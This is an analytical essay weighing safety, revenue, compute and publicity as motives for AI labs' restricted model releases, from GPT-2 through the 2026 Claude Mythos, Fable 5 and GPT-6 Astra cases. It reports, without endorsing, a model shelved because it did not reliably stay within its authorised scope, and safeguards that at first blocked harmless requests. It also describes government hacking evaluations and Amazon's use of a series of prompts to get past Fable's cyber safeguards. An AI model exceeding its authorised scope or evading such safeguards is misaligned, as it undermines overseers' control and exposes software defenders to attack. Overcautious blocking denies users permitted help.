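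The same finding does not prove that OpenAI's caution prevented any harm, because several groups already had equivalent models. OpenAI later told a US government agency that the lack of significant misuse had made it confident enough to publish the full weights. That response would be expected from either a cautious lab or one looking for a respectable way to end an unpopular policy.

### GPT-3 and the sale of access

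By June 2020 OpenAI had built GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2. OpenAI withheld the weights and instead offered an API (application programming interface), through which a customer's software could send text to OpenAI's computers and receive the model's reply.

OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access to its models instead of publishing the weights. First, sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. Second, the models were so expensive to run that few organisations except large companies could have used the weights. Third, OpenAI could respond to misuse if it controlled access, but it could not recall a published model.

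Customers had to pass an OpenAI review before launching an application. OpenAI asked how they would deal with misuse, who the users would be and how open-ended the application was. It considered applications riskiest if they let anyone generate large amounts of text on any subject, and it favoured safeguards such as filters, length limits and a human who checked the output. It promised to cut off customers who used GPT-3 for harassment, spam, radicalisation or astroturfing (faking grassroots support).

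Offering GPT-3 through an API let OpenAI both charge users and supervise them, because every request went through OpenAI, which could refuse it. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) pointed out that the lab had once withheld its text generator for fear of misuse and now wanted to sell the technology. OpenAI explained that it had worried about GPT-2 because it could not prevent misuse once the model was public. That position is consistent, and GPT-3's greater ability made control more important, but OpenAI found this way to limit misuse at the same time as it found a product to sell.

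A company that cared only about revenue would also have kept the weights private, since free copies would have undercut its sales. It would probably have reviewed its customers too, to avoid a scandal. The API is therefore little evidence of whether safety or revenue motivated OpenAI. A list of the applications OpenAI rejected, with the income it expected from each, would be much better evidence. So would a record of whether the reviews became more lenient once competitors offered similar models.

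OpenAI said it started with a private beta, a trial for selected users, because it could not foresee all the consequences. The expense of the model and a shortage of chips could also explain the early limits on access. The need for money that Altman described to Musk explains the GPT-3 licence OpenAI gave Microsoft that September much better than a wish to monitor users does.

### The first Claude

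Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and did not release it. In *Core views on AI safety*, published in March 2023, the company said it had chosen to use the model for safety research instead. It had since begun to deploy Claude because "the gap between it and the public state of the art is smaller". Amodei attributes the delay to fear of an arms race. According to Tech Newsday, he said in February 2026 that Anthropic released Claude once somebody else had started such a race. He estimated that the world had probably "gained a few months".

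OpenAI launched ChatGPT first, on 30 November 2022. It became the fastest-growing consumer application in history, according to Daily Sabah, and Anthropic needed about three years to catch up. Amodei calls Anthropic's decision to withhold its model "very commercially expensive".

CSET's *Decoding Intentions* treats the delay as a costly signal, specifically an installment cost, because Anthropic lost possible revenue for as long as it waited. The report credits Anthropic with avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT appeared to provoke, in a passage quoted in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*. Toner, one of the report's three authors, sat on OpenAI's board when it came out, and it led to a confrontation with Altman. She had no obvious reason to flatter a competitor. But the report appeared after ChatGPT's success, and in 2022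 Anthropic probably expected to sacrifice much less than it did.

Publicity is the easiest motive to reject here. Anthropic described the decision only after it had begun to deploy the model, so for most of a year it earned little or no public credit for holding back. OpenAI, by contrast, announced its restraint with GPT-2 on the first day. The delay may have helped Anthropic's reputation since then, but that does not explain well why the company kept quiet in 2022.

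Claude may not have been ready for release in 2022. No outsider has published a test of the spring 2022 version, so the evidence of its quality comes largely from Anthropic. OpenAI's staff put ChatGPT together in about two weeks, which suggests that a lab with a good model could build a chat product quickly, although OpenAI had already been selling access to its models for two years. Anthropic took a few months to launch Claude after ChatGPT appeared. It could have moved faster if it had a finished product and had held back only for fear of starting a race. The delay suggests that Anthropic still had work to do, though it may also have waited on purpose until Claude was less of an advance over public models.

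A lack of chips could have kept a young company from serving millions of people, but not from running a small trial like OpenAI's for GPT-3, so it explains a limited release better than no release. Money may also have affected the timing, however. Anthropic's biggest funder, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, went bankrupt in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, and Google invested about $300 million soon afterwards. Anthropic therefore had a new need for income and a new backer just as, by its own account, its reason for waiting disappeared. It is impossible to tell from the dates alone which of these changes led to the launch.

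Anthropic's founders may also have cared less about products than most founders do. Shortly before leaving OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo that distinguished companies that sell things from companies that work for the public good and recommended a mix of 25% and 75%, according to a Wall Street Journal account carried by To Vima. Those priorities fit the company's stated motive, and they may also have made postponing a launch less of a sacrifice for the founders than it would have been for OpenAI.

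The delay is moderately good evidence that Anthropic wanted to avoid a race, but it did not prevent one. A Reuters report carried by Daily Sabah cites four people familiar with the matter who said OpenAI had at one point considered launching its chat assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022, Altman heard rumours of Anthropic's chatbot and told his staff to produce a rival as fast as possible. If that account is correct, rumours of Anthropic's unreleased model led OpenAI to launch ChatGPT more than three months early, which would cancel much or all of the time Amodei thinks the world gained from the delay.

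In a 2023 discussion under a copy of Anthropic's essay, one commenter put the probability that somebody at OpenAI had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude at about 30%. Another replied that Anthropic still deserved credit, since it could have launched first and probably attracted a lot of investment. Both may be right, because the first comment is about the effect of building Claude and the second is about the motive for withholding it. A lab that wants to avoid a race has to keep its models' abilities secret as well as withhold the models, which is difficult when researchers at competing companies know each other.

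### GPT-4's missing details

OpenAI released GPT-4 to paying customers in March 2023 but withheld details of how it built the model. The GPT-4 technical report does not disclose the model's size or architecture (the design of its network), the hardware and compute used in training, the training data or the training method. OpenAI attributed the omission to "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models.

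Few labs have stated mixed motives so plainly. The admission about competition is credible because it earned OpenAI no moral credit and invited the complaint that a lab with "Open" in its name was protecting its business. Sutskever told The Verge that week that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition, but that this would change as models grew more powerful.

His prediction resembles one he made to Musk in 2016, that OpenAI would become less open as it got closer to building AI. The safety reason therefore predated 2023. It was also hard to separate from the commercial one, because a description that helps a careless developer build a dangerous model also helps a careful competitor. OpenAI said it planned to share more details with outside parties who could advise it on how to balance competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. A lab worried only about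 competitors would have had little reason to offer that, although such a promise is easy to make.

In 2019 OpenAI disclosed GPT-2's size and design to other developers but withheld the full model from users, whose misuse it said it feared. When it released GPT-4 in 2023, it sold users access to the model but kept the size and design secret from other developers. Some of this change reflects the API, which let OpenAI supervise users in a way it could not in 2019. But the new secrecy most affected researchers and rival labs, as one would expect if competition was the main reason. Competition can count as an established motive for withholding GPT-4's details, but how much safety contributed to the decision is unknown.

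### How the four cases compare

| Model | What the lab held back | Sales it gave up | Explanations that remain plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | The full weights, for nine months | None, as it had no product | Fear of misuse, setting a precedent, publicity |
| GPT-3 | The weights | None; keeping them made sales possible | Control of misuse, revenue, limited compute at first |
| First Claude | The whole model, for most of a year | Possibly very large, though hard to foresee | Fear of a race, an unfinished product |
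| GPT-4 | Design and training details | None; secrecy protected sales | Competition, with safety as a further reason |

In all four cases, the lab kept the model for its own use and went on to build a stronger one. Rivals soon had comparable models each time. The restrictions delayed wider access to this level of capability by months at most, and perhaps by less in Claude's case.

The four cases are also less independent than they seem, because some of the people who withheld GPT-2 later withheld Claude. Amodei signed the GPT-2 announcement, and his team also launched GPT-3. Their consistency across two companies is some evidence of a lasting concern about releasing models, but their decisions at the two companies are not independent evidence about labs in general. By the time Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos in 2026, its leaders had been arguing about such decisions for at least seven years.

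The cases differ most in what the labs risked. OpenAI had no sales to lose in 2019, and its later secrecy helped its business, so neither shows that it would accept a loss for safety. Only Anthropic gave up possible sales. Its decision to wait is the best evidence of caution in these years, but it did not publicize the decision at the time, so outsiders have to rely mostly on its later account of how good the model was and why it waited.

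## Claude Mythos and the restricted releases of 2026

Claude Mythos Preview is easier to judge than the Claude that Anthropic withheld in 2022. A British government institute tested Mythos Preview the month Anthropic announced it, so observers can compare the stated danger with test results. Two months later, Anthropic sold a closely related model to the public, so observers can also see which parts of the restriction it kept once it had better safeguards.

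### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

According to the model's system card, Anthropic staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026, after an alignment review. The public learned of the model through a data leak in March (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Anthropic announced it on 7 April together with Project Glasswing, a programme that gave defenders early access so they could find and fix flaws in important software.

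Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (tokens are the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes). Anthropic promised $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations and up to $100 million in usage credits, so participants could do much of their work with the model free of charge.

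Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of the model's skill at hacking. Quartz (2026) reported the company's claim that the model could find and exploit software flaws on its own, and that only the most skilled human researchers were better at it. Quartz (2026) also reported that a small group of people used the model without permission on the day of the announcement, and that Anthropic said its investigation had found the breach confined to an outside vendor's systems.

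Anthropic then extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. On 9 June it released two products built on the same model. Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to organisations that already had the preview, and Claude Fable 5 went on general sale. When a Fable customer makes a risky request about hacking, biology or chemistry, the system routes it to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* explains. It also reroutes attempts to copy the model, which have more to do with competitors than criminals.

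| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it | Price per million tokens (input / output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | 11 launch partners and over 40 other organisations | $25 / $125 |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 | Organisations that already had Mythos Preview | $10 / $50 |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | Anyone, with some abilities blocked | $10 / $50 |
| 12 June | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | No customers, after a government order | – |
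| 26 June | Mythos 5 | A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers | $10 / $50 at launch |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 | Vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists | $8 / $40 |

In June, Anthropic released Mythos 5, a stronger model than Mythos Preview, which it had withheld. Mythos 5 was slightly better at hacking in Anthropic's own tests, and the company switched off those abilities for the public because it considered them dangerous. The release was therefore not an admission that the withheld model had been harmless all along, although critics sometimes describe it that way.

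### How dangerous the model was

An attacker has to find a flaw in software and then work out how to exploit it. Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview was a leap forward in both skills, but the evidence is much better for exploiting flaws than for finding them.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government, has tested the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

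The simulated network was an easy target because it had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms that would have exposed a real intruder. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed to complete a second simulation.

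In May the institute reported on a newer version. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives it 6 successes out of 10 on the company network and 3 out of 10 on the second simulation, which no model had completed before. By then OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, which completed the company network in 3 of 10 runs, as many as Mythos Preview in April. (The Decoder had reported an earlier count of 2 out of 10.)

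This result looks bad for Anthropic's case, since its rival was selling a model that had matched the original Mythos score, but ten runs per model are too few to measure a difference precisely. If two equally capable models had nine successes between them in ten runs each, chance would split those successes 6 to 3 or more unevenly over a third of the time. The AISI figures are therefore compatible with the newer Mythos having a large advantage or none.

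A broader comparison favours Anthropic. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, combines about 15 tests, most of which measure how well a model exploits flaws. It puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). According to Epoch AI, some people thought the models were equal because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, and because several of the tests were too easy to separate the two.

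Sceptics also point out that GPT-5.5 went on sale without causing a catastrophe. If Epoch is right about the gap, GPT-5.5 is a poor stand-in for Mythos. According to Axios, OpenAI also lets only vetted researchers and partners use its models' hacking abilities without restriction. The launch therefore did not test what happens when anyone can.

Anthropic's claim about finding flaws is harder to assess. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The increase could be due to Mythos Preview, but Glasswing also provided up to $100 million in credits for the search. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent as much on running them.

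A start-up called AISLE claims that even small open-weight models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Epoch AI reports this claim without saying how much code AISLE showed the models, and the result depends heavily on that. Judging whether a short passage of code is safe is easier than finding the faulty passage in an entire program, where a model has to search perhaps millions of mostly harmless lines without raising more false alarms than people can check. AISLE's claim therefore supports the view that small models can recognise a flaw when shown the faulty code, but it does not show that they could have done what Mythos Preview did.

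The maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, provided a more natural test, using code that other AI tools had reportedly already scanned. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools at finding flaws. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, rated the model on par with elite security researchers, though the model found no new types of flaw. Both reports can be accurate, because code that good tools have already searched has fewer flaws left to find.

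Epoch AI concludes that the model's hacking abilities were not just hype, and that releasing them widely would probably have forced defenders to repair flaws much faster. This makes caution a credible motive and weakens the crudest publicity charge, that Anthropic invented a danger to advertise an ordinary product. But the test results don't rule out other reasons for withholding the model, such as a shortage of chips.

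### Whether Anthropic was short of compute

OpenAI told investors that Anthropic was holding Mythos back because it lacked compute. Adepu's *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns* summarises OpenAI's position as a belief that Anthropic lacked the infrastructure to train and deploy a model of that size. Anthropic had already trained the model, so OpenAI was wrong about training. A shortage of compute for deployment is plausible, but OpenAI had no direct view of Anthropic's capacity, and it competes with Anthropic for investors' money, so it gains if they think its rival is short of chips.

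The best public evidence for a shortage is the price. At $25 and $125, Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token as Opus 4.8, which suggests that it was expensive to run. Anthropic also sells much of its service by subscription, and the research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that a $200 plan buys about $8,000 worth of Claude use at list prices. With plans that generous, Anthropic would have had trouble adding a model five times as expensive without strict limits. The test in April that removed Claude Code from the $20 plan for some new customers is also consistent with a shortage.

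By June the price had dropped by 60%. Anthropic may have found a cheaper way to run this class of model or obtained more chips, and either would have made a wide release easier. The April price may also have had little to do with costs, since credits paid for much of the participants' use. The full $100 million in credits would buy 800 billion output tokens at the April price. That is not good evidence that Anthropic had chips to spare, because $100 million is only about 0.6% of the company's third-quarter revenue.

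Anthropic did improve its safeguards before the June release. It built the system that sends risky requests to Opus 4.8 and tested it by attacking it. Dianne Penn, who leads product management for research at Anthropic, told Nolan that the company was releasing Fable 5 then largely because it had more confidence in its guardrails. That explanation was consistent with Anthropic's statement in April that wider access would depend on whether it could build sufficient safeguards.

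New compute may have arrived in the same two months. Outsiders can't tell from public announcements of chip deals when the chips began working or which models they served, and Anthropic treats such information as sensitive. The timing of the release therefore fits both explanations.

The restrictions Anthropic kept after June are more useful evidence. An answer about network security takes about as much compute as an equally long answer about tax law. Anthropic now sells tax advice from its strongest model to anyone who pays, but it sells that model's full help with hacking only to organisations it has vetted. The price per token is the same. A lab that was only short of chips would limit how much customers used the model, whatever they asked about.

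Anthropic also restricts hacking abilities in cheaper models. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Claude Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 67.6% on a test of multi-stage attacks, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic put Opus 5.5 on general sale in September, but security teams must apply to use its advanced hacking abilities. By then the company was restricting an ability wherever it appeared instead of withholding one expensive model. Fear of misuse or liability would explain that, but a shortage of compute would not.

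A chip shortage could still have contributed to the complete restriction between April and June. With plenty of chips, Anthropic might have released a version sooner, with cruder safeguards that refused anything resembling a security question. Penn admitted that even Fable 5 blocked some harmless requests at first. Internal forecasts of demand and capacity from before 7 April, along with dated results for each version of the safeguards, would help separate the explanations. The company's account would look strong if the safeguards failed in April and passed in early June, but not if they were good enough in April and the chips arrived in May.

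### Publicity, prices and convenient safety reasons

Anthropic got attention by withholding Mythos. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads President Trump's council of technology and science advisers, complained that Amodei had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". Sacks has repeatedly accused Anthropic of spreading fear to shape regulation, yet he conceded that there was "some truth to it". His concession is more credible than praise from one of Anthropic's partners because he had no wish to help the company.

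The dates are some evidence of a publicity motive. Anthropic confidentially filed for its stock market listing just over a week before it released Fable 5, so a frightening announcement in April and a product with revenue in June would both have suited the company. But the dates would have been the same if Anthropic had feared misuse in April and finished its safeguards in June.

Anthropic has kept the hacking restrictions for months, even after the news coverage faded, and has applied them to less famous models. This is decent evidence that publicity wasn't the only motive, since the company would have had little reason to do this for attention alone. But the later restrictions also cost little. Anthropic said its early data showed that at least 95% of Fable sessions ran without handing anything to Opus 4.8, so the company can sell most of what customers want and still look careful. The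 complete restriction in April and May cost much more.

Another suspicion is that Anthropic limited access so it could charge more. A seller can start with the customers who will pay the most, then lower the price for everyone else. The drop from $25 to $10 fits that pattern, but giving the first customers up to $100 million in usage credits does not. Anthropic might have offered the credits to make those customers dependent on the product, although most of the launch partners were already large technology companies with access to other models.

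In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, published in Stratechery in June, the business analyst Ben Thompson writes that Fable impressed him enough to accept that the cautious release of Mythos was justified. He still sympathises with the cynics, because Anthropic's safety reasons keep leading to decisions that benefit its business. He thinks the company is sincere, but that its staff see themselves as the only people who take superintelligence seriously, and that this belief makes it easy for them to justify whatever also benefits Anthropic.

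Thompson's best example is Anthropic's decision, announced with Fable 5, to keep records of all use for 30 days, even for business customers to whom it had promised to keep nothing. Anthropic said it needed the records to detect attempts to get around the safeguards. Thompson points out that records of real work are also among the most valuable materials for improving a model. Anthropic said it would not train on them, but he notes that it had not handed them to a third party or done anything else to bind itself, and he suspects it eventually will.

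By November, Anthropic was developing a system to run its safety checks on records stored in a customer's own infrastructure. The company says this will be compatible with keeping no data itself. If Anthropic delivers the system, it will give up the records that Thompson expected it to exploit. A company that had used safety as a pretext for collecting data would have little reason to build such a system. But Anthropic may also have made the change to keep business customers who objected to the original policy.

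Thompson's wider argument is hard to test because he selects decisions in which safety and profit agreed. Amodei lists decisions in which he says they conflicted, including Anthropic's strict limits on biology, which some rivals use as a selling point against the company.

Even so, Thompson identifies a problem that the usual argument about sincerity does not address. If Anthropic's leaders believe that the company's success makes the world safer, they can honestly give a safety reason for almost anything that helps the company. An outsider with proof of their sincerity would still not know what they would refuse to do.

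### What four months cost Anthropic

On 21 October Amodei posted a long reply on X to Nathan Calvin, the chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI. Calvin had criticised Anthropic's response to complaints about a leaked draft of an AI safety bill. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money but made AI safer. One was delaying Mythos. He wrote that Anthropic had its first models of this class in February, did not make them generally available until June, and "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

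The dates are fairly well supported. The system card puts the first internal use in late February, and the March leak confirms that the model existed well before its announcement. But Anthropic did not have a finished product for all of the 15 weeks between 24 February and 9 June. Epoch AI distinguishes the early version from a much stronger one that Glasswing participants received on 7 April, so the company was still improving the model during the first six weeks. Any lab would also need some time to test a model before selling it. Anthropic had a model good enough for outside customers, and chose not to sell it generally, for closer to nine weeks.

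No outsider has measured Anthropic's lead directly, but two estimates bear on it. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that the jump to Mythos Preview amounted to more than eight months of progress in two, but it compares the model with earlier progress, not with rivals. Epoch's figures put Mythos seven months ahead of the trend in hacking and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 three months ahead. That is a gap of four months, or slightly less because GPT-5.5 came out later. "Several months" is therefore a reasonable but very uncertain estimate of Anthropic's lead over its main competitor in hacking, where Mythos was strongest. Its lead in ordinary office work or programming may have been shorter or longer.

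Anthropic seems to have still had some of this lead in June. Thompson found that Fable made both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 "feel small and dumb". That is one person's impression, but it comes from an article that also criticised the company, and it fits Amodei's claim that Anthropic gave up only part of its lead.

Anthropic lost sales during those weeks, but its own engineers could use Mythos from February. Withholding a model from customers may even help a lab's research, since it leaves more chips for the staff. Anthropic mainly gave up the chance to sell something nobody else could offer, though Amodei's phrase "model lead" makes the sacrifice sound as if the company had slowed down.

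Anthropic probably expected this loss when it made the decision. Glasswing was meant to give defenders time before other developers had similar models, so the company must have thought its advantage would be short. This makes the delay better evidence of its motives than the decision to withhold Claude in 2022, when the loss was hard to foresee. It is still impossible to say how much money was at stake. Anthropic charged Glasswing participants for use beyond their credits, and it may have given up few sales by choice if it lacked the chips to serve more customers anyway.

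Other commentators disagree about how much credit the delay deserves. Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions on Amodei's list involved substantial sacrifice. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on the blog Tech Trenches, observes that four months of holding back Mythos led to a defensive post on X, while a six-week training delay in November came with a legislative programme and headlines. The comparison is meant as a criticism of the November announcement. It also suggests that Anthropic did not take full advantage of the larger sacrifice, since Amodei did not describe what the company had given up until a critic challenged him, four months after the Mythos delay ended.

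The restriction may also have given defenders useful time. In October Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting flaws. If so, defenders with access to Mythos had about six months before a model of similar ability appeared from a developer Anthropic didn't control. Anthropic has an interest in making the danger look serious and itself look farsighted, so an independent test of GLM-5.3 would be more convincing.

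### The government's restrictions in June

Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government forced Anthropic to switch it off. Anthropic did not choose the shutdown, so the motives behind it belong in a separate account.

*A warning from Amazon* (Nolan, 2026) pieces together the events from several news reports. Amazon's researchers had used a series of prompts to get information about cyberattacks that Fable's safeguards should have blocked. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials about it. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and runs Anthropic's models on its cloud service, so it had no obvious interest in damaging the product. One unnamed source said the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the model.

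The next evening the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered people outside the United States and non-citizens inside it, including some Anthropic employees. Anthropic said the only way to comply was to disable both models for everyone. The US government had never before used export controls to stop a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

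The two sides disagree about what led to the order. Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, that he refused, and that officials then acted reluctantly. A source familiar with Anthropic said the company got 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had heard nothing before then about a threat to national security. Anthropic argued that the method was narrow and had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without any trick.

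Thompson asks why a company that had called Mythos so dangerous would fight a government that was restricting it. A company that cared only about sales would have fought, but so would a cautious company that thought the officials had misjudged the risk. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford who also works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones. His assessment supports Anthropic's judgement about this weakness, so the company's resistance is poor evidence that it put money ahead of safety.

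The government partly reversed itself on 26 June. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that officials allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed unavailable for the time being. That is hard to explain if officials were worried only about how much harm each model could do. They may have trusted a few vetted customers with a strong model more than the public with a weaker one.

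On the same day, OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would go only to customers approved by the Trump administration, about 20 at first. OpenAI said it was restricting the release at the government's request and that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. It also said the model did not cross the company's own risk threshold, though it was adding stronger safeguards and releasing the model in phases because of uncertainty about the model's abilities.

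Official pressure can count as an established motive here, which is rare in these cases. OpenAI said it limited customers because of an official request, and it objected to the practice. A lab that wanted credit for caution would have had good reason to present the restriction as its own idea. The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's closure of Fable 5. Neither restriction should be listed as a voluntary safety measure, and any estimate of what Anthropic gave up for safety should exclude the sales it lost in the weeks after 12 June.

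The intervention also makes later releases harder to interpret. Earlier that month, Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for the government to vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. After Fable's removal, an official told Axios that any future model more capable than Mythos would have to go through the government first. A lab that has seen a rival lose its best product overnight has a strong commercial reason to restrict dangerous abilities, even if its leaders don't worry about them. Anthropic made its decision in April, before all of this, so it is better evidence of what a lab will do without an order.

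### GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

In September OpenAI similarly gave different users different levels of access to its strongest model. On 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cyber danger in its safety framework. Two days later it began offering Astra to a limited number of organisations and said that paying ChatGPT users would get it within days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. According to a September Axios report, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, only a small group of testers would have the model's full abilities. OpenAI plans to widen that access through a programme called Daybreak.

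A shortage of chips is a poor explanation for this arrangement, for the same reason as with Fable and Mythos. OpenAI offered the model to a very large number of subscribers and blocked certain kinds of request. It had told investors that Anthropic's restriction was due to limited compute, but later placed a similar restriction on its own model, citing safety. Its accusation could still be right, because Anthropic had at first withheld the entire model, but OpenAI's decision shows that a lab serving a mass market can choose to restrict hacking abilities.

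OpenAI gave up less with Astra than Anthropic did with Mythos. Its safeguards were ready when it announced the release, so it could start selling the model's ordinary abilities within days, while Anthropic waited two months. It could also learn from Anthropic's experience with safeguards and with the government. The limits on Astra are consistent with fear of misuse, fear of liability and a wish to avoid an order like the one in June, and OpenAI has published nothing that distinguishes between these motives. Its later decision to shelve the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, concerned a different danger from customer misuse, since that model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

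Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September with restricted initial access, as Business Today reported in *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). A limited release is weak evidence of any particular motive, since labs often start with a few customers to find faults or avoid overloading their computers. Google had been a Glasswing partner and had seen what happened to Fable, so it had technical and political reasons to be careful.

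How Google widens access to Argon should reveal more about its reasons for restricting the model than the initial limit does. If Google opens the whole model to everyone as soon as it has enough capacity, the early restriction was probably due to a chip shortage or ordinary testing. If it sells the model widely but limits hacking or biology requests to vetted customers, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, a chip shortage is unlikely to explain the remaining restriction. Outsiders would still have to work out whether Google was worried about misuse or about how the Commerce Department might respond.

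## Restrictions aimed at competitors

The hacking limits on Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra apply to every customer the lab has not vetted, whether or not that customer builds AI. Other restrictions apply only to competitors, or to customers that competitors own. These can be a better test of a lab's motive. A lab that fears careless developers should refuse them even if they are no commercial threat, and keep serving careful competitors. A lab that wants to protect its lead should do the opposite. In practice, most labs seem to regard their main competitors as both careless and threatening.

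### Contracts and the customers labs cut off

Large labs forbid customers from using their models to build competing ones. In August 2025, Anthropic's commercial terms barred customers from using its service to "build a competing product", according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, and OpenAI says xAI has similar terms.

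These clauses provide almost no evidence of a lab's motives. A lab that has spent billions of dollars on a model may want to stop customers from learning from the model's answers and then undercutting the lab, or it may not want to help careless developers. Both motives lead to much the same clause, so labs with very different reputations for caution use it. Labs' decisions about whom to cut off, and when, are more informative.

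In early June 2025 Anthropic cut most of the access to Claude it sold to Windsurf, a maker of AI coding software. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, complained of "less than five days of notice", as quoted in DevX's *Anthropic cuts Windsurf’s access to Claude*. News outlets had reported that OpenAI was buying Windsurf for about $3 billion. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan confirmed that these reports were the main reason and said it "would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). Van Klinken (2025) pointed out in *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic (update)* that nobody had yet confirmed the purchase.

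Kaplan also said that Anthropic was short of compute and wanted to keep it for lasting partners. A shortage explains why Anthropic had to limit some customers' access, but not why it chose Windsurf. OpenAI's purchase fell through in July. Another start-up, Cognition, bought Windsurf instead, and Windsurf's users got Claude back that month. The shortage is unlikely to have eased just as OpenAI dropped out.

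Commercial rivalry can be considered an established motive in the Windsurf case, because Kaplan's admission did not flatter his company and he did not claim that OpenAI's ownership would make the product more dangerous. The same programmers would have used the same model regardless of who owned Windsurf.

Two months later Anthropic revoked OpenAI's own access to Claude. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic had found OpenAI's engineers using Claude Code before the launch of GPT-5. Anthropic called this a violation of its terms. OpenAI had also connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with OpenAI's models at coding, writing and safety. The American Bazaar reported that OpenAI called its practice "industry standard", and that Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

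That exception fits a concern about safety, since a lab that feared OpenAI's carelessness would want it to keep testing models. But it would also suit a lab that wanted to hinder a competitor without appearing to obstruct safety work. Competition explains the decision better, because Anthropic publicly complained about a broken contract rather than danger, though it never admitted a competitive motive as Kaplan did with Windsurf. Logs of OpenAI's requests to Claude would help show whether its engineers were mostly running comparisons, a use Anthropic would then have cut off before promising to allow it, or writing code for GPT-5, which would give Anthropic a real but still commercial grievance.

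Anthropic does not withhold its models from every competitor. Google was one of the launch partners that received Mythos Preview, while OpenAI was not among those Anthropic named. Anthropic may have trusted Google more, but Google also owns a large share of Anthropic. The programme was meant for defending software, so this access does not show that Anthropic would let Google's researchers use Mythos to build a better Gemini.

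### OpenAI and Cursor

OpenAI faced a similar decision in 2026. SpaceX, which had merged with Musk's xAI in February, announced in June that it would buy the company behind Cursor, a popular coding tool, for $60 billion in shares (Shah and Kalia, Reuters, 2026). SpaceX wanted a coding product to compete with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and it had been training a model with Cursor for months (Fortune, 2026). The purchase closed on 14 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor and proposed ending access on 12 November.

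OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms. Twitter, now part of SpaceX, had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought the company, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI added that more capable models gave it "a new level of accountability" for how customers used Astra. It would not supply Astra to Cursor at all.

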